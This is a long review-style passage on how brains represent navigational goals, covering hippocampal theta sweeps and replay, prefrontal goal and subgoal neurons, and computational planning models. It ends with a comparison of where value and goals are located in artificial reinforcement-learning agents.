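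To show that sweeps guide choices, experimenters would have to change the sweeps. Joshi, Comrie and colleagues (2026) made a start in *Disruption of theta-timescale spiking impairs learning but spares hippocampal replay*, but theta rhythms organise much more than the direction of sweeps. A more selective method may be to inactivate an area on one side of the brain that sends input to the hippocampus. *A bihemispheric circuit mechanism underlies alternating theta sweeps in parahippocampal networks*, a conference abstract, reports that this biases sweeps towards the opposite side. If sweeps guide choices on the Honeycomb maze, the inactivation should make rats choose platforms on that side too often.

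Sweeps last only a fraction of a second. Replay, which occurs when the animal is still, was also biased towards the goal in these rats, but it too is brief. A rat on a long journey may need a longer-lasting record of its destination.

### A destination held throughout the journey

*The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals* (Basu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2021) reports a neural signal of the goal's location in rats running along a two-metre track with ten water wells. The rats had to alternate between two of the wells, and after at least six correct choices in a row the experimenters switched to a new pair. Because the rats ran past other wells on the way, the experimenters could compare neural activity when a well was the destination with activity when the rats only passed it.

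The firing of the orbitofrontal neurons differed much more between wells when the rat was going to stop at them than when it ran past. In most neurons that responded to location, firing also depended on how much of the journey the rat had completed, as it does in some other frontal neurons. A decoder could identify the next destination from about a second before the rat set off until it arrived. The activity switched from the starting well to the destination without passing through the wells in between, unlike a theta sweep.

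When a rat was about to go to the wrong well, the decoder identified that well as accurately as it identified correct destinations. The neurons therefore signalled where the rat was going rather than where the water was. The value codes reported in other orbitofrontal studies do not easily explain this signal, because all the wells gave the same kind of reward. The rat presumably still expected water at the wrong well, so the result does not show whether the neurons signalled the destination itself or the place where the rat expected a reward.

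Basu and colleagues also tested whether the activity affected behaviour. In three rats, they used light to make orbitofrontal neurons fire for six seconds. The rats made more errors when the stimulation began as they set off than when it began as they started licking at a well. They had mostly recovered by the next journey, so they had not forgotten the task. This is stronger evidence of a causal role than exists for theta sweeps, but the stimulation disrupted the neurons' activity without sending the rats to any particular well. If experimenters reproduced the pattern for one well and the rat then ran there, that would show that the pattern sets the destination.

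## Hippocampal replay and whether it is planning

When a rat stops to eat or rest, its place cells often fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through its surroundings. These *replay* events usually occur during *sharp-wave ripples*, bursts of hippocampal activity that oscillate 150 to 250 times a second, whereas theta sweeps occur mainly while the rat is moving. Some replays trace the route the rat is about to take, as if it were planning, but others trace routes it doesn't take. Neuroscientists therefore disagree about whether replay helps an animal decide where to go or helps it preserve memories.

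### Detecting and decoding a replay

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, recorded 103 to 250 hippocampal cells at once in each of four rats. They first looked for moments when the rat was almost still and the combined firing of the cells rose more than three standard deviations above its average. They discarded bursts that lasted less than 50 milliseconds or more than two seconds, or that involved fewer than 10% of the cells.

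Next, they estimated which location best explained the spikes in each 20-millisecond window, moving the window forward 5 milliseconds at a time. Yu and colleagues later used the same formula for theta sweeps. A burst counted as a replay if its estimates formed a path that had at least ten steps, each shorter than 20 cm, and ended at least 40 cm from where it started. Between 25% and 44% of the bursts in each session met these criteria. The average replay lasted about a tenth of a second, and the longest covered almost two metres.

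Unrelated firing can also look like a path. To estimate how often this happens, Pfeiffer and Foster ran two tests on each replay. In one, they shuffled the place fields among the cells 5,000 times, and in the other, they shifted the fields to random positions 5,000 times. For each of the 2,028 replays, fewer than 100 of the 5,000 repetitions in each test produced a path that met the criteria.

The criteria affect how much replay an experimenter finds. In *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021) used a decoder that allows the path to change speed or jump, and found continuous paths or locations in about 95% of ripples. Their main results stayed the same with a simpler decoder.

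### Replays before the journey home

Pfeiffer and Foster's rats searched for chocolate milk in an arena two metres square with 36 identical wells. After drinking at the home well, a rat had to find a single filled well at an unpredictable location, called the random well, and then return to the home well, which the experimenters had refilled without any signal. The home well stayed fixed throughout a session but moved each day. The rats reached it faster and more directly than they reached the random wells, so they remembered where it was. No random well repeated during the first 19 trials of a session, so each of those journeys home combined a new starting point with the remembered goal.

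When the rats were away from the home well, their replays often ran from their current position to that well. More of these replays ended there than at any other well, and when the home well moved on the second day, the endpoints moved too. Neither the time the rats had spent at the home well nor the distribution of place fields explained this pattern. When the rats were at the home well, their replays showed little bias toward the random well where they had just found milk.

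Pfeiffer and Foster compared replays with the rat's actual route by drawing circles of increasing size around the rat and measuring the angle between the points where the replay and the route crossed each circle. Suppose a replay heads due north, and the rat arrived from the south and then leaves 10° east of north. The angle is 10° for the future route and 180° for the past one. Replays away from the home well matched the future route better than the past one, including during the first 19 trials. The rats did not tend to face the way they were about to go, so the replays were not simply following the direction the rat was facing.

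When a rat was about to go somewhere other than home, its replays still matched the route it would take, and their representation of the home well was weaker than in replays before a trip home. The home well was presumably worth as much to the rat in both cases, so this comparison is the experiment's best evidence that replay reflects the current destination.

Other experiments link replay to goals. Yu and colleagues found that replays on the Honeycomb maze matched the direction of theta sweeps better than they matched paths the rat had already taken. *Spatial Learning Drives Rapid Goal Representation in Hippocampal Ripples* (2022), in which rats learned a goal without goal-oriented theta sequences, reports that ripples quickly came to represent the new goal.

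In *Hippocampal place cells construct reward related sequences through unexplored space*, rats saw food in an arm they could not enter. While the rats rested afterwards, their place cells fired in an order that matched the cells' later firing when the rats ran through that arm. The paper's reviewers objected that the sequences ran backwards as often as forwards, which they would not expect if the rats were imagining the way to the food.

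### Replays that do not match the next choice

The home well was also the only place in the arena that reliably supplied milk, so the rats may have replayed it because of past rewards. Gillespie and colleagues designed a task to separate the two explanations. Four rats chose among eight arms, only one of which held a large reward. After a rat had collected 4 to 15 rewards there, the reward moved to another arm without warning. Before each choice the rat had to wait at a port for 2 to 20 seconds, which gave it time to plan.

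If rats replayed the arms at random, each arm would account for 12.5% of these replays. While the rats were searching for the new reward, the arm that had held the previous one accounted for about 20%, even though they had stopped going there. Replays of the arm they were about to choose were more frequent than chance in only two of the four rats, and the effect was small. The arm they had just visited was replayed less often than chance.

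This pattern hardly changed after the rats found the new reward and kept returning to it. All four rats replayed the new arm more than usual only after about five rewards. Replay of the old arm peaked several trials after its reward had gone and remained high while the reward moved at least twice more, but the rats' visits to that arm returned to normal within a few trials. Among the arms that had not held a reward that day, the rats were more likely to replay those they had not visited recently.

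Replay did not predict mistakes either. The rats replayed the correct arm at least as often before a wrong choice as before a right one. A statistical model that used the number of replays of each relevant arm was barely better than chance at telling correct trials from errors. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that replay helps preserve memories of important places and of places the animal has not visited for a while.

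Their explanation could account for the preference for the home well, but it less easily explains why Pfeiffer and Foster's rats replayed it less when they were about to go elsewhere. The difference between the tasks may also matter, because a well-trained rat that remembers the correct arm has little left to plan, while a rat in an open arena has to work out a new path from each starting point.

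In an earlier experiment that Gillespie and colleagues cite, four rats could run to food on one side of a T-maze or water on the other, and the experimenters made them hungry or thirsty on different days. Hungry rats favoured the food, but their replays shifted towards the water, and thirsty rats showed the reverse. The shift appeared before the rats had run the maze that day, so that day's choices could not have caused it. If replays ended at the rat's goal, they should have followed its needs, as goal-directed lever pressing does.

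Rats can also replay a path to a place they avoid. In 2017 Chun-Ting Wu and others found that rats shocked in one part of a track replayed the path to it before turning away. This could still be planning, since a rat can reject a route by predicting where it leads, but the replayed path would then end at a threat rather than a goal.

*Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* found little sign of such planning in a maze with safe arms and shock arms. Most replays occurred at the reward site between trials and favoured neither kind of arm. Diekmann and Cheng (2023), in *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure*, suggest how dangerous places could be replayed without planning. Their simulation selects experiences to replay by strength and similarity, and temporarily suppresses those it has just replayed.

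People may use replay for both planning and memory at different times. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths before a choice, especially when planning was more useful. After learning the result, they replayed paths they had visited less often in the recent past. Timing by itself doesn't explain the conflicting results in rats, because Gillespie and colleagues found that rats replayed old and neglected places before the choice.

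### Updating the most useful values

Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, propose that replay improves an animal's stored values. Each replayed step updates the value of one action, much as real experience would, and the most useful step to replay is the one that would most increase future reward:

priority = gain × need

*Gain* is how much the update improves the animal's choice at a place. *Need* is how often the animal can expect to be at that place, discounted for delay:

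gain(s) = Σ π_new(a|s) Q_new(s, a) − Σ π_old(a|s) Q_new(s, a)

need(s) = Σ γⁱ P(at s after i steps)

Q_new(s, a) is the value of action a at place s after the update, and π(a|s) is the probability of choosing that action before (old) or after (new) the update. The sums for gain run over the possible actions, and the sum for need runs over future steps. *Exploring replay* explains that the theory's formula follows from the change in expected reward when an update changes the animal's policy.

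Suppose a rat has been turning left or right at random in the T-maze, and has just found food worth 1 in the left arm. With γ = 0.9, replaying the left turn raises that turn's value from 0 to 0.9, while the right turn's value stays at 0, so the rat will now always turn left. The gain is 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.45. If the rat is at the start, one step from the junction, the need is 0.9.

| Situation | Gain | Need | Priority |
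|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, after finding the food | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| At the start, already always turning left | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Never returning to this maze | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

An unexpected reward produces gain at the step just before it. Updating that step produces gain at the step before that, so replay should run backwards from the reward. Before a run, need is greatest for the places ahead, so replay should run forwards. In this theory, a replay may include the food because the food changes the best choice along the way, whether or not the rat is pursuing it.

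Human evidence offers some support for the idea that replay is planning. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* found that people with more replay during rest were more likely to change their choices appropriately after rewards changed. Kleinman and Foster, in *Spatial localization of hippocampal replay requires dopamine signaling*, report that dopamine links reward and novelty to where rats replay. That result fits a value-based theory of replay, but it could also mean that dopamine marks certain experiences as important.

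One objection to Mattar and Daw's theory is that an animal would have to know how useful a replay will be before performing it. They say the theory identifies the best memories to replay in principle, but doesn't explain how the brain finds them. A more damaging problem is that the theory predicts a preference for updates relevant to the animal's current goal, and the hungry and thirsty rats did not show this preference.

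### Reactivating memories by context

Zhou, Kahana and Schapiro (2026), in *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation*, explain replay with a model that doesn't calculate value. In their model, an animal links each place to a *context*, a blend of recent experiences weighted toward the latest. If a rat runs through places A, B, C and D, the context at D contains more of C than of B, and more of B than of A. The animal forms these links faster in new or rewarding places.

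When the animal is awake, replay usually begins with the place where it is resting. Reactivating that place brings back its context, which makes its neighbours on the route more likely to be replayed next, and each subsequent place has the same effect. The model doesn't repeat places within a replay. It has a 10% chance of stopping at each step, and it also stops if it reactivates something unrelated to the task.

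A rat that has reached food at D will therefore tend to replay C, B and A, while a rat waiting at A will tend to replay B, C and D. Mattar and Daw's theory predicts the same two directions, so direction alone is a poor test of which theory is right.

The context model also makes replay less likely to begin with places the animal has experienced repeatedly. Huelin Gorriz, Takigawa and Bendor (2023), in *The role of experience in prioritizing hippocampal replay*, found a related effect in sleeping rats. Replay of a track increased with the number of laps the rats had run on it, but was lower if they already knew the track well.

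Zhou and colleagues reproduced many replay results with a single set of parameters, although they aimed to match general patterns, not exact numbers. They assume that the brain suppresses familiar experiences but don't model how. Nothing in the model depends on the next choice, so it fits Gillespie and colleagues' results better than Pfeiffer and Foster's. Pfeiffer and Foster suggest that including the current goal in the context might explain some of their findings, but the model would then need a separate source for the goal.

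### Imagining actions before taking them

In some theories, attractor networks in the frontal cortex plan without replay. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) instead proposes that the prefrontal cortex decides when to plan and the hippocampus supplies imagined paths. The researchers trained an artificial agent to find rewards in mazes using a recurrent network, whose activity carries over from one step to the next.

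At each step, the agent could either move or perform a *rollout*, an imagined sequence of moves sampled from its own policy. The result went back into the network and could change the next move. A rollout that reached the reward made the agent more likely to take the imagined first move, while one that failed made it less likely. Planning took time the agent could have spent moving, so it learned to plan when the benefit outweighed the delay.

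This theory predicts that individual replays affect the choices that follow, but Gillespie and colleagues found no such effect. Their result does not rule the theory out, because an agent that plans only when planning helps might rarely plan in a familiar task. A stronger test would compare replay on easy and difficult routes and check whether a replay that fails to reach the reward makes the rat try another direction.

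Even in this agent, a rollout ends wherever the imagined moves lead, which is not necessarily the goal. The agent can learn from a rollout that ends in the wrong place.

### What happens when experimenters disrupt ripples

Experimenters can detect a ripple as it begins and interrupt it with a brief electrical pulse. Pfeiffer and Foster cite two experiments in which interrupting ripples during sleep or rest slowed spatial learning. The animals were not about to choose a route, so these experiments support a role for ripples in storing memories.

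Interrupting ripples in awake rats impairs some choices but not others. Shantanu Jadhav and others trained rats to visit the two outer arms of a W-shaped track alternately, returning to the middle arm each time. With their ripples interrupted, the rats made more mistakes when choosing an outer arm, which required them to remember the last one they had visited. They were normal at learning to return to the middle arm, so they evidently did not need intact ripples to reach a fixed destination. The rats could have made the mistakes because they failed to recall the previous arm or because they failed to plan the next journey.

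*Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals could take new routes to a familiar goal without a working hippocampus. But the goal in Pfeiffer and Foster's experiment moved every day, so replay might still matter when an animal has only recently learned where the goal is. Replay may not be enough for learning, however, because Joshi and colleagues impaired learning by disrupting the timing of theta activity while leaving replay intact.

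These interruptions show that ripples contribute to memory or choice. But they affect ripples regardless of which path the ripples represent, so they don't show that a rat needs to replay the path to a particular well to go there.

### Replay of a skill without the hippocampus

Replay also occurs outside the hippocampus. In *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus*, Thompson, Rollik and colleagues (2026) trained mice to poke their noses into five ports in a fixed order. Learning to do this from memory depended on the dorsolateral striatum. Early in training, disrupting plasticity there with a drug after a session set the mice back about a day's progress.

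Thompson and colleagues then looked for recurring firing patterns in the striatum with a method that used no data on the mice's behaviour. Different patterns matched different parts of the port sequence. The patterns recurred during sleep, often faster than when the mice were awake and more often forwards than backwards. When several occurred together, they usually followed the order of the task. The content of the replay predicted how much the mice later improved. Striatal replay continued after complete damage to the hippocampus on both sides.

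Replay can therefore help an animal consolidate a sequence of movements without representing a path to a remembered place. The results from sleeping mice show that a forward sequence leading to reward need not be a navigation plan, but they don't show whether awake hippocampal replay guides a choice.

### Testing whether a replay ends at a goal

To identify a goal in replay, an experimenter would have to change the rat's destination while keeping its memories and the rewards the same. Suppose a rat has visited two wells equally often and equally recently, and both always give the same reward. The rat must visit both to complete the trial, and a sound signals which to visit first. If replays before departure usually end at the first well on the route, and switch when the sound changes, differences in past reward cannot explain them. Doubling the reward at the second well would be a further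 check, because a replay of the immediate goal should still end at the first. If the rat goes to the wrong well first, the replay should end at that well.

The experimenter would then need to interrupt only replays that end at one well. Igor Gridchyn and others did something similar in sleeping rats. They disrupted replay of only one of two environments, which impaired the rats' later memory of the goals there. In an awake rat, the timing of the impairment would help distinguish planning from memory. If the rat fails to reach the well on the next journey but finds it normally later, the interrupted replay probably helped to set or reach that destination. A lasting impairment would suggest that the replay was preserving the memory of the well.

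## Goals and subgoals in the prefrontal cortex during multi-step tasks

An animal on a long journey may have to pass through other places to reach its destination. It has to remember the final goal while it works out each *subgoal*, or intermediate target. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex carry information about both.

Hoshi (2013), in *Cortico-basal ganglia networks subserving goal-directed behavior mediated by conditional visuo-goal association*, treats choosing a goal and choosing an action as separate steps. For example, a red light means "stop" whether the person squeezes a brake lever, presses a pedal or stands still. To find neurons that signal the goal, experimenters therefore have to vary the movements that achieve it.

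### A maze that separates goals from movements

Hajime Mushiake, Naohiro Saito, Jun Tanji and others trained monkeys to move a cursor through a maze on a screen. *Increased Firing Irregularity as an Emergent Property of Neural-State Transition* (Sakamoto, Katori and colleagues, 2013) describes the task. The cursor started at the centre, and a red square showed the final goal for one second. A second after the square disappeared, the experimenters blocked one or two of the four possible paths on some trials. After another second the cursor changed colour, and the monkey moved it one position at a time to the goal to earn a reward. More than 89% of trials took three moves or fewer.

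The monkey moved the cursor by rotating its left or right forearm in one of two directions. Each of these four movements sent the cursor in a different direction, and the experimenters changed the pairings after every block of 48 trials. Together, these changes separate three things that usually go together:

| Comparison | Final goal | First position | Arm movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same goal, usual path open or blocked | Same | Different | Different |
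| Up-left-left or up-right-right | Different | Same | Same |
| Same route, new arm–cursor pairing | Same | Same | Different |

Sakamoto and colleagues recorded 887 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. Of these, 259 were selective for the final goal but not for the first position on the way to it, which the researchers call the *immediate goal*. Another 148 switched their selectivity from the final goal to the immediate goal while the monkey was preparing to move. One of these neurons initially fired most when the final goal was at the top right, but later fired most when the monkey was planning to move the cursor up from the centre.

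To identify the switches, the researchers measured how strongly each neuron's firing depended on the final goal (F) and the immediate goal (I) in windows of 100 milliseconds. They then calculated

index = (I − F) / (I + F)

If F is 3 and I is 1, the index is −0.5, and if F is 1 and I is 3, it is +0.5. A neuron counted as switching if its index went from negative to positive and its selectivity for the immediate goal was statistically significant when the index peaked. Because the researchers selected neurons by this rule, the clear switch in the group's average activity is not independent evidence that switching is common.

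The maze task also cannot separate the position reached in the first step from the direction of that step, because the cursor always started at the centre. A neuron that appears to signal the position above the centre could instead be signalling an upward cursor movement. It is not signalling a particular arm movement, because the pairings between arm and cursor movements changed.

Other neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex signalled later steps before the monkey had moved. One might fire if the second cursor movement was going to be to the left, and another if the third was. Activity in the primary motor cortex, by contrast, mainly followed the arm movements. The researchers concluded that the lateral prefrontal cortex plans the events that actions will cause rather than the movements themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *The Brain's Executive Is An 'Event Planner'* (2006).

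A goal signal could also be a memory of an earlier goal, which complicates the study of replay. In an experiment by Aldo Genovesio and others, monkeys chose each new goal based on what had happened on the previous trial. Bownds (2006), in *Future and previous goals represented by different neuronal population the prefrontal cortex*, reports that prefrontal neurons reflected either the previous goal or the future one, but rarely both. An animal that confused the two might keep pursuing a goal it had already achieved.

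### How a neuron could switch from goal to action

The switch happens before the cursor changes colour, so the signal to move does not cause it. Katori, Sakamoto and colleagues (2011), in *Representational Switching by Dynamical Reorganization of Attractor Structure in a Network Model*, suggest that the network reorganises itself. Their model has four groups of excitatory neurons, and different pairs of groups represent two goals and two actions:

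| Information | Active groups |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 | A and B |
| Goal 2 | C and D |
| Action 1 | A and D |
| Action 2 | B and C |

When goal 1 appears, it activates groups A and B, and the strong connections between them keep them active after the goal disappears. Continued firing gradually weakens those connections and strengthens the ones from A to D and from B to C. The pattern of A and B active together becomes unstable, and the network can settle into A and D instead. Group A has then switched from signalling goal 1 to signalling action 1.

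A network that is about to change state should be easily disturbed. In line with this, Sakamoto and colleagues found that the switching neurons fired more irregularly just before the switch and more regularly afterwards. Neurons that continued to signal the final goal also became more irregular in their firing, so irregularity alone does not predict a switch. On some trials, the blocked paths gave the monkey new information during the delay, which could have helped trigger the switch.

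### Progress towards the next goal

In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) report that thirteen mice learned to collect water from four places, in a fixed order, on a grid of nine platforms. After the fourth reward, the first became available again. The locations changed from task to task, but there were always four in a loop. Experienced mice made use of this loop on the first lap of a new task, taking the shortest route from the fourth reward back to the first more often than expected by chance, although they had not yet made that journey for a reward.

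The researchers recorded from the medial frontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, in seven of the mice. They found that 74% of the neurons responded to the mouse's progress towards its next reward, wherever that reward was. Progress means the fraction of the journey time that has passed. Some neurons fired early in the journey, some midway and some shortly before the end. A neuron that fires in the middle third would be active from 3 to 6 seconds into a 9-second journey and from 5 to 10 seconds into a 15-second one.

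Many of these neurons peaked too early in the mouse's progress toward a reward to be a simple value signal, since value keeps rising as the mouse gets closer. The same was true of some of the distance neurons in bats. Firing that steadily increased or decreased with speed, acceleration, elapsed time or distance did not explain the results either.

A more complicated value code is harder to rule out, because neurons that each preferred a different level of value would also fire one after another. Comparing routes of different lengths helps to distinguish this code from a progress code. If only the next reward counts, the last three places before it have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, as in the T-maze. A neuron tuned to a value of 0.81 would fire halfway along a six-step route but not on a two-step route, where the value never falls below 0.9. A progress neuron would fire halfway along both.

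The recorded activity stretched and compressed with the distance between goals, which favours the interpretation that it tracks progress rather than value. But every reward was the same, so El-Gaby and colleagues never varied value directly, for example by doubling the water at one location.

The progress signal does not identify the goal, because the same neuron fires midway to any reward. It resembles signals in the hippocampus that indicate the stage of a journey. The medial entorhinal cortex provides much of the hippocampus's spatial input. *A division of labour across frontal–entorhinal circuits for mapping space and behaviour*, a 2026 conference abstract about the same task, reports that this region mainly signalled the mouse's location and only weakly signalled its progress.

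### When a memory is also a forecast

Some of the neurons that El-Gaby and colleagues recorded also fired most on one of the four legs of the loop, such as the journey from the second reward to the third. This tuning did not carry over to new tasks, where 24% of the neurons kept the same leg, close to the 25% expected by chance.

The researchers propose that each of these neurons is tied to a particular step, such as collecting water at platform 6, and fires a fixed number of legs after it. If platform 6 comes first in one task and third in another, the neuron will fire on a different leg in each. In a task left out of the analysis, 39% of the neurons fired at the predicted delay, again compared with 25% by chance. The effect is statistically strong, but the behaviour of many neurons remains unexplained.

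In a loop of four, three legs after the last visit to platform 6 is also one leg before the next. A memory of the last visit can therefore serve as a plan for the next one, which makes memory and plan hard to tell apart. El-Gaby and colleagues found that stronger firing at a neuron's usual time predicted that the mouse would return to the associated step on the next lap, even when the return was tens of seconds away. This held after they accounted for the mouse's choices on the previous ten laps. Stronger firing at other times did not predict a return. These results suggest that the activity contains more than a record of past choices, but nobody changed the activity to see whether the mouse would go somewhere else.

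A maze with a new goal on every trial would break the link between past and future. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* describes such a maze, where a visual cue marks each goal and heading straight for it is not always the shortest route. The mice mostly chose turns that shortened the route, and relied less on the goal's direction. The preprint *Structured and flexible representations in medial-frontal cortex support goal-directed navigation* (Doohan, Jensen and colleagues, 2026) connects medial frontal activity with this kind of behaviour. It shares several authors with El-Gaby and colleagues' paper.

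### Planning with a separate population for each future step

*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* (Jensen, Doohan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that neurons that signal several future steps at once could work out a plan as well as store it. The theory's network, called a *spacetime attractor*, has one population of neurons for the present and one for each future step. Each neuron in a population represents a place. For instance, a neuron in the third future population fires when the animal expects to be at that neuron's place after three moves.

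The network plans as follows:

1. The animal's current location activates the matching neuron in the population for the present.
2. Each future population receives information about which places will be rewarding at that time.
3. Neurons for neighbouring places at consecutive times excite one another. Neurons for different places at the same time compete.
4. Activity is spread over many places at first, then settles on one continuous path.
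5. The animal moves to the place represented in the next-step population, and the rest of the plan shifts forward by one step.

Once the network has settled, the activity r of the neuron for place i at future step δ (here a number of steps, not a prediction error) is proportional to three factors multiplied together:

r(i, δ) ∝ e^(βR(i, δ)) × Σ A(i, j) r(j, δ−1) × Σ A(k, i) r(k, δ+1)

R(i, δ) is the reward at place i at that time, and β sets how much rewards matter. A(i, j) is 1 if the animal can move from j to i, and 0 otherwise. The first factor favours rewarding places, the second favours places the animal can reach from the previous step of the plan, and the third favours places that lead to the next step.

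Suppose a rat is at the junction of the T-maze and has to move at every step. Food worth 1 will be in the left arm after one step, and the same amount will be in the right arm after three. Jensen and colleagues usually set β to 9, so the reward factor is e⁹, or about 8,100, for an arm with food and 1 for a place without it.

| Steps from now | Place with food | Settled plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Junction |
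| 1 | Left arm | Left arm |
| 2 | None | Junction |
| 3 | Right arm | Right arm |

No reward favours the junction at step 2. It wins because it is the only place that connects the left arm to the right.

An agent with a single value for each place cannot represent this plan. It might rate both arms highly, but it would not record which to visit first. In the simulations, a temporal-difference learner did well only when the goal never moved, while an agent using the successor representation also handled a new goal on each trial. Both failed when the goal moved during a trial, but the spacetime attractor succeeded. An agent that stored a separate value for every place at every time could also solve the problem, so the limitation is in storing only one value per place, not in using values at all.

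The researchers designed this network by hand, so they also trained ordinary recurrent networks to see whether the same solution would emerge. In the hardest task, the reward at each place changed at every step. Training corrected only the next action, but the networks learned to represent the whole future path. The connections between their representations of consecutive steps had a correlation of 0.91 with the layout of the maze, compared with 0.72 for the layouts of other mazes. Networks trained on simpler tasks did not reliably develop such representations, which suggests that many laboratory tasks may be too easy to require them.

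The theory assumes that the animal already knows the layout and the future rewards. In an unfamiliar place, Jensen and colleagues expect the brain to try out possible paths one by one, perhaps using hippocampal sequences. They acknowledge that existing recordings cannot test the theory. If it is right, stimulating the neurons that represent being in a certain place three moves ahead should make the animal more likely to be there three moves later.

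### Inferring a sequence of moves from the goal

Donnarumma, Parr and colleagues (2026), in *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, apply a similar idea to the monkey maze. Their model has an upper level that plans cursor movements and a lower level that carries them out. In the upper level, 15 populations each represent one option (up, down, left, right or stay) at one of three steps. Other populations represent the cursor's expected position.

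In one simulation, the goal is one position up and two to the left, and walls block a first move to either side. Before the goal appears, the model assigns roughly equal probability to the possible movements. The goal then makes some final moves more likely, and this information passes back to the earlier steps, while information about the starting position passes forward. The blocked first moves lose activity immediately, leaving up and down to compete for the first step, while left and right compete for the second. The populations for "up first", "left second" and "left third" win and stay active together, as the neurons in the monkeys did.

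Information from the last step can therefore change the first step before the monkey moves. That would be difficult in a network that represented only one step at a time, because it would no longer represent the first step when it reached the last one.

The match with the recordings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the modellers built a separate population for each step into the model. The simulation shows how such populations could settle on a route, but not why the brain would have them, though Jensen and colleagues' trained networks provide some evidence on why. Neither theory readily explains the 148 neurons that switched from representing the final goal to representing the first step, since each population in these models keeps the same role throughout. Katori and colleagues' model explains the switch, but it plans only one action.

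In both theories, the plan is separate from the information that produces it. Donnarumma and colleagues give their model a goal, while Jensen and colleagues give theirs a map of future rewards, and the destination emerges as the network settles. A signal for a future place could therefore mean that the animal had a fixed goal, or that the place was on the most rewarding route.

### When the prefrontal signal is not needed

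Both theories assume that prefrontal activity guides behaviour. Sajid, Zhou and Castro-Alamancos (2026), in *Medial prefrontal cortex encodes but is not required to generate goal-directed actions*, tested this assumption in a simpler task. When mice heard one tone, they had seven seconds to cross into another compartment to avoid a foot shock. In a harder version, a second tone meant they had to stay where they were, because crossing brought a brief shock. A third tone had no consequences.

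The researchers recorded inhibitory neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex. Much of the activity that seemed task-related came from movement, and the visual cortex showed similar activity. After they accounted for movement and for activity before the tone, the prefrontal neurons as a group still distinguished correct avoidance from other behaviour in the harder version. The neurons were more active when a mouse crossed to avoid a shock than when it crossed during the harmless tone, and more active when it correctly stayed put than when it ignored the harmless tone.

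Sajid and colleagues then used light to silence the medial prefrontal cortex. In six mice they inhibited the neurons directly, and in 13 others they activated the inhibitory neurons, which suppressed almost all nearby firing. The mice learned to cross at the normal rate and still avoided the shock. They were slightly worse at staying put, but the impairment was less than 15%, and silencing the visual cortex had a similar effect. Although the medial prefrontal cortex encoded the correct response, the mice therefore hardly needed it to respond correctly.

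The brain may still use the signal despite this result. Another region might take over when the prefrontal cortex is silent. The mice also only had to cross or stay, which requires no sequence of subgoals, and crossing may have become a habit. Earlier experiments on avoidance also gave mixed results. In one study of rats, prefrontal damage slowed learning if it came before training but had no effect if it came afterwards. In some studies of mice, inactivating the region impaired avoidance.

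Shen (2026), in *Hierarchical goal representations within prefrontal subregions for navigation*, reports a different outcome in animals that alternated between two final goals and had to pass through the same subgoal on the way to each. Orbitofrontal neurons signalled the immediate destination, as in Basu and colleagues' experiment, while medial prefrontal neurons signalled the final goal throughout the journey. Disrupting orbitofrontal activity with light made the animals worse at reaching the immediate destination. Disrupting medial prefrontal activity at any point made them choose the wrong final goal more often. The conference abstract omits the number of animals, but the results suggest that the two regions contribute to different parts of the task.

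The medial prefrontal cortex may also supply goal information to other regions. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, silencing a part of the thalamus that links the prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus weakened hippocampal goal signals but left place signals intact. This pathway could be one source of the goal input that Yu and colleagues' model of theta sweeps requires.

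The contrast between avoidance and navigation may partly reflect the tasks' different demands, but an animal's history also matters. Arlt, Barroso-Luque and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive experience alters cortical involvement in goal-directed navigation*, found that the cortex's role in a navigation task depended on what the mice had learned before. Two animals could therefore perform the same task equally well, and show cortical activity while doing so, even if only one of them needed that activity.

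## Where value, error and goals can sit in an artificial agent

Neuroscientists have to work out from recordings and interventions which parts of a brain compute value and which set the goal. The builders of an artificial agent know some of this in advance, because they decide what the network receives, what it outputs and which errors adjust its *weights*, the strengths of the connections between its units. But they don't know what else the network learns to represent, or which of those representations it still uses after training, when the weights are fixed.

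### Four designs

A *deep Q-network* takes in a situation, such as the screen of a video game, and outputs a value Q(s, a) for each possible action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest value. During training, a separate program calculates the error

δ = r + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This is the temporal-difference error applied to actions. Q′ comes from an older copy of the network, which, as Jensen explains, keeps the training stable. After training, the value estimates are the network's output and determine the choice. The error no longer exists. The design also has no particular place for a target. If the agent always heads for a coin, the network may represent the coin as its destination, or it may only assign higher values to the moves that lead there.

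An *actor-critic* agent has a policy (the actor), which outputs a probability for each action, and a critic, which estimates the value of the situation. Training makes an action more likely if things turn out better than the critic predicted, and less likely if they turn out worse. The agent doesn't need the critic to act. *Attention-Privileged Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a design in which the critic receives the exact state of a simulation, the actor receives only its own observations, and only the actor is used after training.

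A *goal-conditioned* agent receives its goal as an input. The agent in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) received a camera image, the forces on any object it held and a goal, and produced a value prediction and a policy. The input shows what the experimenter asked for, but the agent could ignore it and go wherever the reward usually was during training. *Habits and goals in synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that received its goals only after training. With its weights fixed, it searched for an internal "intention" that it predicted would lead to the desired observation.

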